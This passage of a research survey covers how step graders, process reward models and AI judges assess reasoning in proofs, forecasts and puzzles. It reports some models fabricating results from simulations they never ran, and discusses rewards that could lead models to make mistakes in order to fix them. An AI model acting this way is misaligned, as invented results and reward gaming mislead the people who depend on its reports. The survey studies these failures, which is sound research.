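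The judges were usually too lenient. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best across subjects, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed. Two judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, which doesn't affect whether the steps follow.

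In complex analysis, by contrast, two judges scored proofs an average of 0.14 and 0.15 points lower than experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think this was because experts accepted unstated steps in routine integrals, while the judges marked proofs down for omitting the derivations. A judge can therefore be too strict in one branch of mathematics and too lenient in another, because specialists in each branch leave out different steps.

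Changing the rubric barely affected GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, which was 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. The experts had used only the expert rubric, so a judge that fully followed the course rubric should have agreed with them noticeably less. The experts didn't strictly follow their instructions either. They often deducted half the marks or more when a proof used an advanced theorem to avoid its central argument, although their rubric didn't require this.

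Other studies have found differences in strictness between judges given the same task:

- *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) writes a separate rubric for each approach to a problem, so that an unusual route does not lose marks. On the same proofs and rubrics, Gemini 2.5 still gave scores 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 on the seven-point scale. It gave partial credit where the newer model gave none, but was more reluctant to award full marks. Human grades were closer to Gemini 3.1's.
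- *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes one model that gives too much credit and another that gives too little. Only about 30% of the proofs in its sample deserved a pass, so a judge that failed every proof would agree with people 71.5% of the time.
- Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, found that AI judges sometimes deducted too much and missed valid partial reasoning in a university exam. Telling them to be generous with partial credit brought every model family's grades closer to the human ones.

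Newer models are better at the simpler task of separating fully correct proofs from the rest. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests on olympiad proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 85.4% accuracy across the two groups, where guessing would give 50%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) proposes rewriting a proof into modules and having a model check each one separately, to get some of Lean's precision without a full translation.

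### Certified and understood

A proof can be formally complete before any person understands it. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which an AI system proved in 2026, shows how formal completeness and human understanding differ. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial in 0-or-1 variables stays between 0 and 1 and its value varies enough, then changing some single variable must make a noticeable difference on average. It follows that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one.

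According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup's system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case then read the proof and began a shorter exposition for experts. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he has not yet understood the proof himself. He believes it both because of the Lean certificate and because human experts have gone over the proof and understood it.

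The second reason would add little if validity were all that mattered, since a computer checks millions of small steps more reliably than people do. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Experts who understand a proof can also explain why the result is true and use its ideas elsewhere. Their exposition would fail in Lean because it is in ordinary prose and leaves routine steps to the reader.

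A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimisation problems. It too had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, complained that it cited earlier work without discussing why that work applied, and that she could not read it without AI help. The proof met Lean's standard as fully as the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture did, but many of its steps would have failed OpenAI's own 30-second rule.

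### Sound steps that miss the answer

A solution can also fail when every step is sound. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in questions that require several facts. One question was whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. The model correctly stated that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It correctly concluded that Jewison was born first, but then gave "*Please Give*" as its answer.

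The researchers selected 866 questions for which the supplied evidence supported exactly one answer, and had three models answer each, giving 2,598 responses. For each response, two annotators checked whether the evidence and earlier steps supported each step, whether the trace addressed the question, and whether it established the submitted answer. An adjudicator settled disagreements and inconsistencies, which affected 31.7% of the responses.

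In 313 responses, the trace either did not address the question or did not establish the submitted answer. Every step was sound in 145 of these (46.3%), which made up 7.0% of all responses with only sound steps. In 69 of the 145, the trace established the right answer but the model submitted a different one, as with *Moonstruck*. In 51, the trace addressed the wrong question, and in 25 it stopped too early.

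A grader that checks only deductive validity could catch many of these failures by treating the final answer as one more step. For example, "Jewison was born first, so the answer is *Please Give*" is invalid. This check would miss a trace that answers the wrong question, because its conclusion may still follow from its premises. To catch that error, the grader has to compare the whole trace with the question.

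Graders that only check claims against evidence missed most of the 145 cases. Chu and colleagues set three existing graders of this kind to flag no more than 5% of reliable traces. At that setting, the best one found 11.0% of the cases, but 40.8% of the traces with unsound steps. A judge that compared the trace with the question found 66.7% of the traces that pursued the wrong question. Another judge, which compared the trace with the answer, found 56.5% of the cases in which the model had established the right answer but submitted a different one.

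Chu and colleagues found that, across three benchmarks and three models, existing fine-tuning methods made answers more accurate and individual steps sounder, but made traces less likely to address the question and establish the submitted answer. Their own method trains a model to change its trace when the question changes and its answer when the trace changes. It improved both the steps and the links between question, trace and answer, though 6.2% of responses still had sound steps that did not address the question or did not support the answer.

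## Can steps be graded by how well beliefs follow the evidence?

Deductive validity is of little use to a grader when the evidence leaves a conclusion uncertain. For example, a doctor can reason well about a test result and still not know whether the patient is ill. Probabilistic coherence suits such cases better because it concerns whether degrees of belief are consistent with each other and change by the right amount when evidence arrives.

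The axioms of probability constrain beliefs held at the same time. They imply, for example, that a claim can't be more probable than something that follows from it. If a trace gives a film a 30% chance of scoring at least 95 with critics but only a 20% chance of scoring at least 90, a grader can find the mistake before any reviews come out.

Bayes' rule governs how beliefs change. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

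$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

### Where beliefs should go on average

The rule has a less familiar consequence. Before the evidence arrives, a reasoner can list the beliefs that each possible result would produce. Their average, weighted by the probability of each result, must equal the present belief:

$$\sum_{E} P(E)\,P(H\mid E)=\sum_{E} P(H \text{ and } E)=P(H)$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. In the medical test example, the patient starts with a 1% chance of having the condition. A positive result has a probability of 9.8% and raises the chance to about 9.2%. A negative result has a probability of 90.2% and lowers it to about 0.1%. The weighted average is 0.9% + 0.1%, which is the original 1%. So someone who expects the evidence to raise their confidence should raise it before seeing the evidence.

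A grader can apply this to a single trace if the solver writes down in advance what each result would mean. Suppose the solver writes that a positive result would raise the chance of illness from 1% to 60% and a negative one would leave it at 1%. The average chance after the test would then be above 1%, however likely each result is, so the solver has made a mistake. The grader can tell this without knowing whether the patient is ill.

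### The Martingale Score

Few traces state their beliefs so fully. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, therefore look for a pattern across many traces. An AI judge reads each trace and puts a number between 0 and 1 on the belief it expresses at each stage. The researchers then fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief, $\Delta b$, from the earlier belief:

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon$$

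The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero, because the earlier belief shouldn't predict which way further reasoning will move it. With a score of 0.1, a belief of 80% would tend to move six percentage points further upwards than a belief of 20%.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, meaning the models tended to grow surer of whatever they had leaned towards at the start. The score averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for opinions. Telling models to think critically barely changed the overall average (0.072, compared with 0.075 without any such prompt). When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions,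 none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

For forecasts, He and colleagues could also check accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Models with higher Martingale Scores generally forecast worse, and at a Martingale Score of about 0.04 their forecasts were typically worse than always answering 50%. The researchers did not establish the same link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

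A positive score does not prove that a model broke Bayes' rule. The expected later belief is guaranteed to equal the present one only under the reasoner's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a doctor assumes that 1% of patients have a condition but works in a clinic where half of them do. About half her patients will test positive, and her average belief will rise from 1% to about 4.6%, even though she applies Bayes' rule correctly each time. Similarly, a model that starts out too cautious could earn a positive score by correcting its caution. For forecasting, the score's link with worse forecasts counts against this explanation, but the disputed opinions have no answer key that could rule it out.

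He et al. suggest using the score as a training objective. A developer who did so would need a second objective, because a model that never changes its mind scores zero, which is the ideal score.

### Well supported but false

Correct/incorrect labels fit uncertain reasoning badly. Of 1,000 people who take the medical test, about 902 test negative, and one of those has the condition. Suppose a solver writes for each of them, "The test is negative, so she does not have the condition." The definition of an error in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* includes false conclusions, so a grader who knew who had the condition would pass this step 901 times and fail it once, even though the evidence and reasoning were the same every time.

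The solver could instead write that the chance of having the condition is now about 0.1%. That is right for all 902 people, so an ordinary label works, but only because the problem supplies the figures. When a programmer thinks a memory leak probably caused a crash, a grader has no agreed probability to check that belief against.

Grading against the truth can also encourage guessing. In a game from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 of four without finding the cylinder, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely to hide it. A judge that knows the answer and scores how much of the agent's stated belief is true gives one half for "cups 2 and 4 are possible" and either 1 or 0 for "only cup 4 is possible". The guess also averages one half over many games, so the agent has no reason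 to admit its uncertainty.

Suppose the evidence gives cup 4 a 50% chance. Under the Brier score, an agent that reports 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, while an agent that claims certainty gets 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this proper because people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An answer key can therefore be used to grade uncertain steps well, provided the solver states probabilities and the grader uses a proper rule.

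### Forty steps at 98%

Small chances of error add up over a long trace. If each of forty steps has a 98% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all forty are right is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. A grader that caught every error would find at least one in more than half of such traces, even though the solver had very good reason to believe every step.

Philosophers call this problem the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the author's beliefs cannot all be true. Degrees of belief remove the conflict, because someone can be 98% sure of each statement and 45% sure that all of them are true. The paradox depends on having to accept or reject each statement outright, as correct/incorrect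 labels require.

The probability axioms do not always determine how much doubt builds up over a trace. If a grader knows only that each of forty steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right could be anywhere from 20% to 98%. It is lowest if no two mistakes occur together and highest if all the mistakes always do. A grader could still fail a solver who was 99% sure that the whole trace was right, since nobody can coherently be surer of all the steps than of one of them.

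The PRM in *Linking Process to Outcome* accounts for this accumulation, but its probabilities are the grader's estimates, and the solver can still write the last line with complete confidence.

### Whose belief does a PRM report?

None of the widely used PRMs described so far checks whether the solver's beliefs obey the axioms or Bayes' rule. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes the usual training data as labels marking the first error, and these labels don't record how sure the solver should have been. The probability a PRM outputs is the grader's own estimate that a step is correct or that the solution will succeed, rather than the solver's.

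Recent work that uses the language of belief and uncertainty mostly improves this estimate:

- *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies Bayesian learning to the PRM's own uncertainty about the chance of success.
- *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates PRMs, so that solutions given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. It points out that best-of-N doesn't need calibration, because only the order of the scores matters.
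- *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) asks its judge whether a given step is correct. With 100 labels for calibration, the average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.073 to 0.011.

Nikulkov trains a reward model to satisfy the martingale property, so that each score equals the expected next score. The property then holds for the reward model's predictions of the final reward, but the solver's beliefs can still be incoherent.

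A calibrated PRM's scores may still reflect the evidence more closely than its labels do. If it is trained on labels that record whether steps were true, but its only input is the trace, its best prediction is the probability that the step is true given the evidence in the trace. In the cups game, it would score "the cylinder is under cup 4" at 0.5 wherever the cylinder was, and "it is under cup 2 or cup 4" at 1. But it would also give 1 to "it is under one of the four cups", which uses nothing the agent has found out. And it could grade a stated probability, such as "the chance is 9%", only if someone had decided which figures count as correct.

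### Do models update as the rule requires?

Early results were mixed. In 2024, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* reported violations of the martingale property when models learned from examples in their prompts. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that among models tested before any fine-tuning, the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with Bayes' rule. Chen, Jörke and colleagues ran a stricter test in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026). They asked models for their starting beliefs and for how well each of four hypotheses predicted the evidence, then compared the models' later beliefs with what those figures implied.

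In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models obey the probability axioms separately from how they update their beliefs. For the axioms, they asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether a bookmaker could exploit the answers. When they asked each question in a separate chat, models broke the axioms in more than half of the cases in almost every comparison. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Seeing its earlier answers apparently helps a model keep later ones consistent.

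To test belief updating, the researchers invented families of proteins with made-up names and properties. They gave each model the starting probabilities, the rules linking properties to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. Without written reasoning, every model's probabilities were far from the correct ones. By the end, models put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right family than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact answer, and most of their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

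In a harder version, the calculation had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but models that couldn't run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. A grader that only checked whether beliefs followed from the reported figures would have passed the invented results.

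The probabilities a model states may also differ from the ones it acts on. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* uses diagnosis problems to set out conditions that can expose this mismatch.

### Training on what the evidence supports

Developers can train a model to follow the evidence by having it imitate a reasoner that already does. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a game in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller. The assistant can't see the traveller's preferences, but it sees which flight the traveller chose after each of five rounds. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

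The researchers fine-tuned some models on the traveller's real choices and others on the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. After five rounds, the original Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time. Training on the real choices raised this to 61%, and training on the program's recommendations raised it to 76%. The program's recommendations also worked better for training two other models, and the skill carried over to hotel recommendations and web shopping. They probably worked better because they show what someone could reasonably conclude so far, while the real choices often depend on preferences that can't yet be inferred from the evidence.

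*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what this training had changed. The Gemma model trained to imitate the program agreed with the program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on real choices. When the imitating model disagreed, it was more likely to favour the program's second choice than its third. The researchers could also recover more accurate beliefs about the traveller from this model's internal activity, and changing those beliefs changed its recommendations to some extent. Qiu and colleagues did not grade any reasoning steps, so imitating good guesses was enough to improve the beliefs behind them.

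Sin and colleagues do reward individual steps. Their simulator contains the rules of each game, so it can calculate exactly which answers remain possible, and how probable each is, after every observation. The reward compares the agent's action with what a planner using those probabilities would do. With two cups left, lifting another scores about 0, and naming a cup scores about −7.4 even if the guess is right. Across three models and three benchmarks, this reward raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Supplementing ordinary outcome rewards with an AI judge that was given the answer raised it by 7.9 points, and one standard method that rewarded only final answers lowered it by 1.0.

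Before each action, the agent also wrote down which answers it thought were still possible, but the main reward did not depend on this. When the researchers trained one of the models with a reward for only its written beliefs, it did no better than the untrained model on one benchmark and worse on the other two. The successful agents did not consistently write more accurate beliefs, but they had learned to act on the beliefs they wrote. When the evidence was insufficient and their own notes listed several possible answers, untrained agents answered on 3% to 68% of turns, and trained ones on 0.1% to 2.2%. Grading whether an action fits the evidence may therefore help more than grading the beliefs a model writes down, at least where a simulator can calculate the right belief.

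Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models directly for the martingale property. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted over the first five or so answers before settling, even though the models received no new evidence. Training the early probabilities to match the later ones greatly reduced the drift and left accuracy about the same. Calibration improved in most comparisons. Kim and colleagues note that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true.

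### Where the starting beliefs come from

Coherent beliefs can be badly wrong. The doctor who assumes a prevalence of 1% when it is really 50% will tell a patient with a positive result that the chance of disease is 9%, when it is about 91%. Likewise, a valid deduction from false premises can reach a false conclusion. To catch such errors, a grader could also test calibration on questions with known answers. Checking for incoherence is still useful where no answers are known, because incoherence shows that at least one belief needs to change.

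Somebody also has to choose the starting beliefs, or priors. Filbry and colleagues point out that the correct later belief depends on the prior, so they supplied one. Qiu and colleagues treated every kind of traveller as equally likely, though other priors gave similar results. In Sin and colleagues' games, the simulator supplies the prior. Outside such settings, a grader who picks the prior is deciding part of what the solver ought to believe. Even in medicine, where prevalence figures exist, the grader must choose between the rates for the whole country, the patient's age group and the people a clinic usually sees. Chen and colleagues used the solver's own prior, which avoids imposing one but does not penalise any prejudice it contains.

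Philosophers also dispute whether the norms apply to language models at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, which has no beliefs. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. A model trained only to predict text has states that are defective if they predict the text badly, so it may represent the world without believing anything. Further training that rewards truthfulness can make truth part of what those states are for, and they can then count as beliefs. They conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. On this view, a developer's choice of rewards helps determine whether a model has beliefs to grade.

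Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that language models can never be ideally rational, because they sample the words they use to state probabilities. As a result, the same model can give different probabilities for the same question. Filbry and colleagues' results across separate chats fit this argument, but they raise the question of whether a model's chats belong to one believer or many.

A step grader can avoid these disputes by grading only the beliefs expressed in a trace, as He and colleagues do. A reader who bet on the probabilities in an incoherent trace could lose money whether or not the model believed them.

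## When do shortcuts, guesses and dead ends count as good steps?

Neither deductive validity nor probabilistic coherence depends on how long a solver has to think. Someone who applied them in full to every step could run out of time before reaching an answer, so good solvers take shortcuts, guess, and try approaches that fail. Such steps can be good under ecological rationality, where the standard is how well a method works in the settings where people use it and how much time and effort it takes.

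### Bounded rationality and the dispute over heuristics

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people cannot compare every option, although economists then assumed they did. Instead, people decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, which he later called satisficing. Simon also compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the reasoner's mental capacity as the other, because explaining the behaviour requires looking at both.

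The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied where such shortcuts, or heuristics, go wrong. In a 1983 experiment, they described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most of the students they asked (85%) thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Their answer breaks the probability axioms, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

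Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, denied that this showed bad reasoning. He argued that "probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday speech, and that listeners reasonably assume a description is relevant to the question. He also argued that people reason much better about counts than about the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had already found this effect. In one of their questions about a health survey, asking for counts instead of percentages had cut the error rate from 65% to 25%, but hadn't eliminated the error. They added that they had never denied that heuristics usually work.

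The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop concluded in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that the two sides agreed about more than their rhetoric suggested. The two sides still disagree about what counts as an error. For Kahneman and Tversky, a judgement that breaks the axioms is a mistake even if the habit behind it usually works. Gigerenzer would first ask whether following the axioms would have helped. Grading a reasoning step requires choosing between these two standards.

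### How ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1996) tested a heuristic called take-the-best on the task of saying which of two German cities had more people. They had nine yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each of 83 cities. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city in pairs where only one city has the feature. A team in the top football league had a validity of 87%, a stop on the intercity railway 78%, and being a state capital 77%.

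A solver using take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that separates the two cities, and picks the city that has the feature. Suppose city A has a football team, city B has the railway stop and the state government, and the cities don't differ on any cue more valid than the football team. The solver picks A without checking the remaining cues, even though counting cues would favour B by two to one.

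Whether stopping early does harm depends on the environment. If the best weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other three combined, so looking at them could never change the choice. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 2, the other three together can outweigh the first, so take-the-best will sometimes choose worse than a method that adds up all the weighted cues.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the cues, on 20 real prediction tasks. On the data used to fit the two methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, even though take-the-best looked up only 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression.

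Statisticians explain this by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is how far off a method is on average, variance is how much its predictions change with the particular data it learned from, and noise is the part of the error no method can predict. Suppose the true value is 10. A crude rule that always predicts 9 has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. A flexible method might be right on average but have a variance of 4 because it learned from a small sample, so the crude rule would have the lower average squared error. With four times as much data, the flexible method's variance would fall to about 1 and the two would be equally accurate. With still more data, the flexible method would be more accurate. Take-the-best also needs data to learn the order of the cues, but it has less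 to learn than regression does.

### The price of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) use the term resource rationality for making the best use of limited computing power. The best method has the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the thinking it requires.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example in which a solver must find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solver correctly factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481, but wrongly treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the right answer is 40.

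Suppose the solver had checked that 481 has no prime factor up to 11 and then guessed that it was prime. Of the whole numbers from 12 to 500, 103 pass this check and 90 of those are prime, so the guess is right 87% of the time. Dividing by 13 as well would catch seven of the 13 exceptions and raise the accuracy to 94%. Then dividing by 17 would raise it to 98%, and dividing by 19 would catch the last two exceptions. If a right answer earns 100 points and each division deducts three, only the first two extra divisions are worth doing. If a mistake would be disastrous, all three are worth doing. The theory doesn't supply these point values, so somebody has to choose them.

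### A rule of thumb with no justification

Suppose one solver writes "481 has no prime factor up to 11, so it is prime", and another writes the same about 487, which really is prime. A grader who checks only whether steps are true would fail the first and pass the second, though both solvers used the same shortcut. A logician would fail both. By the ecological standard, both deserve the same grade, which depends on where the numbers come from. The shortcut works well on numbers picked at random but less well on exams, because exam writers tend to choose numbers that look prime but aren't.

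Graders trained on formal proofs are strict about shortcuts and guesses. In the data that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues labelled with the proof checker Lean, unjustified assumptions were the most common type of first error, occurring in 21.3% of the incorrect attempts before filtering. In one proof about groups, a solver asserted without argument that an operation leaves an element unchanged, and both that step and the next got the label "incorrect". This strictness suits a finished proof, but the same assumption could be sensible for a solver deciding which approach to try first.

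A shortcut is harder to grade when it doesn't appear in the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier describe "shortcut reasoning", in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes an invalid argument for it. The guess may rest on a pattern that usually works, but a grader who sees only the argument can't tell whether it does. By contrast, a grader can assess the shortcut in "481 is probably prime, though I have only checked factors up to 11", because the uncertainty is explicit and the reader can see which checks remain.

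### A guess that the solver tests

A guess needs no justification if the solver can check it easily. To find a positive whole number $n$ with $n^2+n=156$, a solver might try 10, get 110, then try 12 and get 156. Since $n^2+n$ increases with $n$, 12 is the only answer, and the solution is complete even though the solver had no particular reason to try 12.

A typical PRM reads only the text so far, so it would have to score "try 12" before seeing the test. The wording therefore matters, because "so $n$ is 12" makes a claim without support yet, while "suppose $n$ is 12" doesn't commit the solver to anything. A PRM trained on rollout labels might score both highly, since the completer can easily reach the right answer from either.

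Whether a guess is worth making also depends on what the solver already knows. After 10 has come out too small, trying 11 is reasonable but trying 9 is a waste. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, makes a similar distinction, scoring acceptable exploration 0, redundant attempts −1, and an exhaustive search that the task requires +1. The AI judges it tested often had difficulty telling these apart. *VersaPRM* is more lenient and accepts a step in the wrong direction if it represents a logical approach.

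Some common measures of wasted thought rely on hindsight. *ARBOR* (2026) describes work that measures overthinking by the number of rounds of solving after the first correct answer, and underthinking partly by the share of the text after the solver abandons its first correct step. These measures are useful to a researcher who has the answer key, but the solver has to work without it, so another round of checking may be a good decision even when it changes nothing.

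### A wrong turn that the solver corrects

OpenAI wanted its AI to learn to recover from failed attempts, but first-error labelling leaves the recovery ungraded. The practice is still in use, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defends it by arguing that a step's correctness may become ambiguous after the first error. Leaving recovery ungraded matters more now that models write long traces. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) found that one model's traces on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, averaged 26 steps and 12 uses of words such as "rethink" or "reconsider".

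Yang and colleagues tested how existing PRMs handle corrected mistakes. They collected solutions with right answers, some free of errors and some in which the solver had made a mistake and fixed it. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 79% of the error-free solutions and 27% of the corrected ones. Rejecting a corrected solution is a failing only if graders should accept mistakes that are later fixed. Under ProcessBench's rules, a corrected mistake is still a mistake, and a grader should report it.

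Yang and colleagues told an AI judge to mark a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. A PRM trained on these labels had an F1 score of 0.83 at classifying single steps, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. But the test used the same rules as the training labels, which gave this PRM an advantage.

Another of their experiments tests whether labels after the first error help. They trained a second PRM on the same solutions, but cut each one off at its first mistake. When the PRMs chose among 64 solutions per problem, the one trained on full solutions was right on 79.2% of MATH problems and the other on 78.0%. On the 2024 AIME the scores were 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The gap on MATH disappeared when they trained the second PRM on more solutions, so that both had a similar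 number of labelled steps. So labels for repairs help a PRM pick right answers, but not much more than extra labels on steps up to the first error.

The January 2026 method in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* instead lowers the score of the mistaken step. An AI judge reads each rollout that reached the right answer and checks whether it got there by correcting the step under evaluation. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the example about 20! and 200,000, every successful rollout from the false factorisation corrected it, so this method would lower the step's soft label from 0.375 to 0 and its hard label from 1 to 0. The repair would keep its credit, since it contains no mistake for later steps to correct.

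The change brought rollout labels closer to human ones. With one 7-billion-parameter completer, agreement with PRM800K's labels rose from 61% to 68% of steps, so about a third still differed. A PRM trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench instead of 30.4. A further stage, which used the PRM to revise labels that differed strongly from its predictions, raised the score to 57.4.

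But besides false statements, the judge's prompt lists a "misleading direction" among the flaws that a later correction can reveal. A sensible approach that happened to fail might therefore count as incorrect, even though OpenAI's labellers could mark it Great.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes grading the argument as it currently stands. The grader would map which statements the solver has derived from which, and remove any the solver takes back. The estimated chance of an error should then rise at the mistake and fall at the repair, and the size of the fall would measure how much the repair helped. The paper presents this as a concept and doesn't test it in an experiment. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains the model to prefer, after a wrong step, a continuation that corrects the error over one that carries on from it, rather than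 scoring the repair on its own.

Rewarding repairs creates a risk that models will make mistakes in order to fix them. A model gains from doing this if the grader gives a bonus for visible corrections and overlooks the mistake, but not if the grader rewards progress, because a full repair then restores exactly the reward the mistake lost. Xie and colleagues saw repeated self-correction when each rubric score applied to a whole response. They blame this kind of incentive, because the score rewarded checking and rewriting whether or not the answer improved.

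A reward can also discourage correction by accident. *CRoS* (2026) examines a reward meant to make answers depend on the written reasoning. Training under this reward inserts errors into a trace and rewards the model if its final answer changes, so a model that corrects the error and returns to its original answer gets nothing. Exploratory steps made up 31% of steps under this scheme, compared with 80% when training rewarded only correct answers and 74% under *CRoS*'s proposed method.

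### When is it worth turning back?

The evidence suggests that the value of backtracking depends on the task, so a grader that treats it as a good habit in general may misjudge some steps. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Sudoku and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For each puzzle, one model learned from full search records, including the dead ends, and another learned only from correct solutions. The second model made many separate attempts, and a program checked whether any was right. With equal computing power, the model that backtracked did worse on CountDown and better on Sudoku.

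On CountDown, the backtracking model had copied the inefficient search in its training data, while the model that never backtracked found quicker routes. The backtracking model had also learned from those search records to write too much. Qin and colleagues trained a third model on records that left out one intermediate step of the search, and it did about as well as the model that never backtracked. So writing out every step of a search can be a bad habit even if every step is correct. Reinforcement learning later helped the backtracking models considerably, because they found better ways to search than the ones they had copied.

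*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length do more self-correction and hypothesis testing, but that these aren't the behaviours most associated with right answers. This doesn't show that they are useless, because hard problems probably lead to both more corrections and more wrong answers.

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that errors in the first step do disproportionate harm in two families of reasoning models. It therefore uses a reward model to discard weak first steps before the generator continues, which cut computation by up to 70% without losing accuracy. There is a good case for grading the first step harshly, because starting again at that point takes almost no extra computation.

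### Charging steps for their length

Most step graders ignore the cost of thinking. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, include part of it. They have a model attempt each problem several times and take the median length of the correct attempts as the target, $L_{\text{target}}$. An attempt of length $L$ above the target incurs a total penalty of

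$$P=\lambda\,\frac{L-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

where the developer chooses $\lambda$, the price of extra length. Steps share this penalty unequally, and those that do least to raise the model's probability of the right answer pay most. Steps also earn a reward for progress, but only when they push that probability above its previous highest value.

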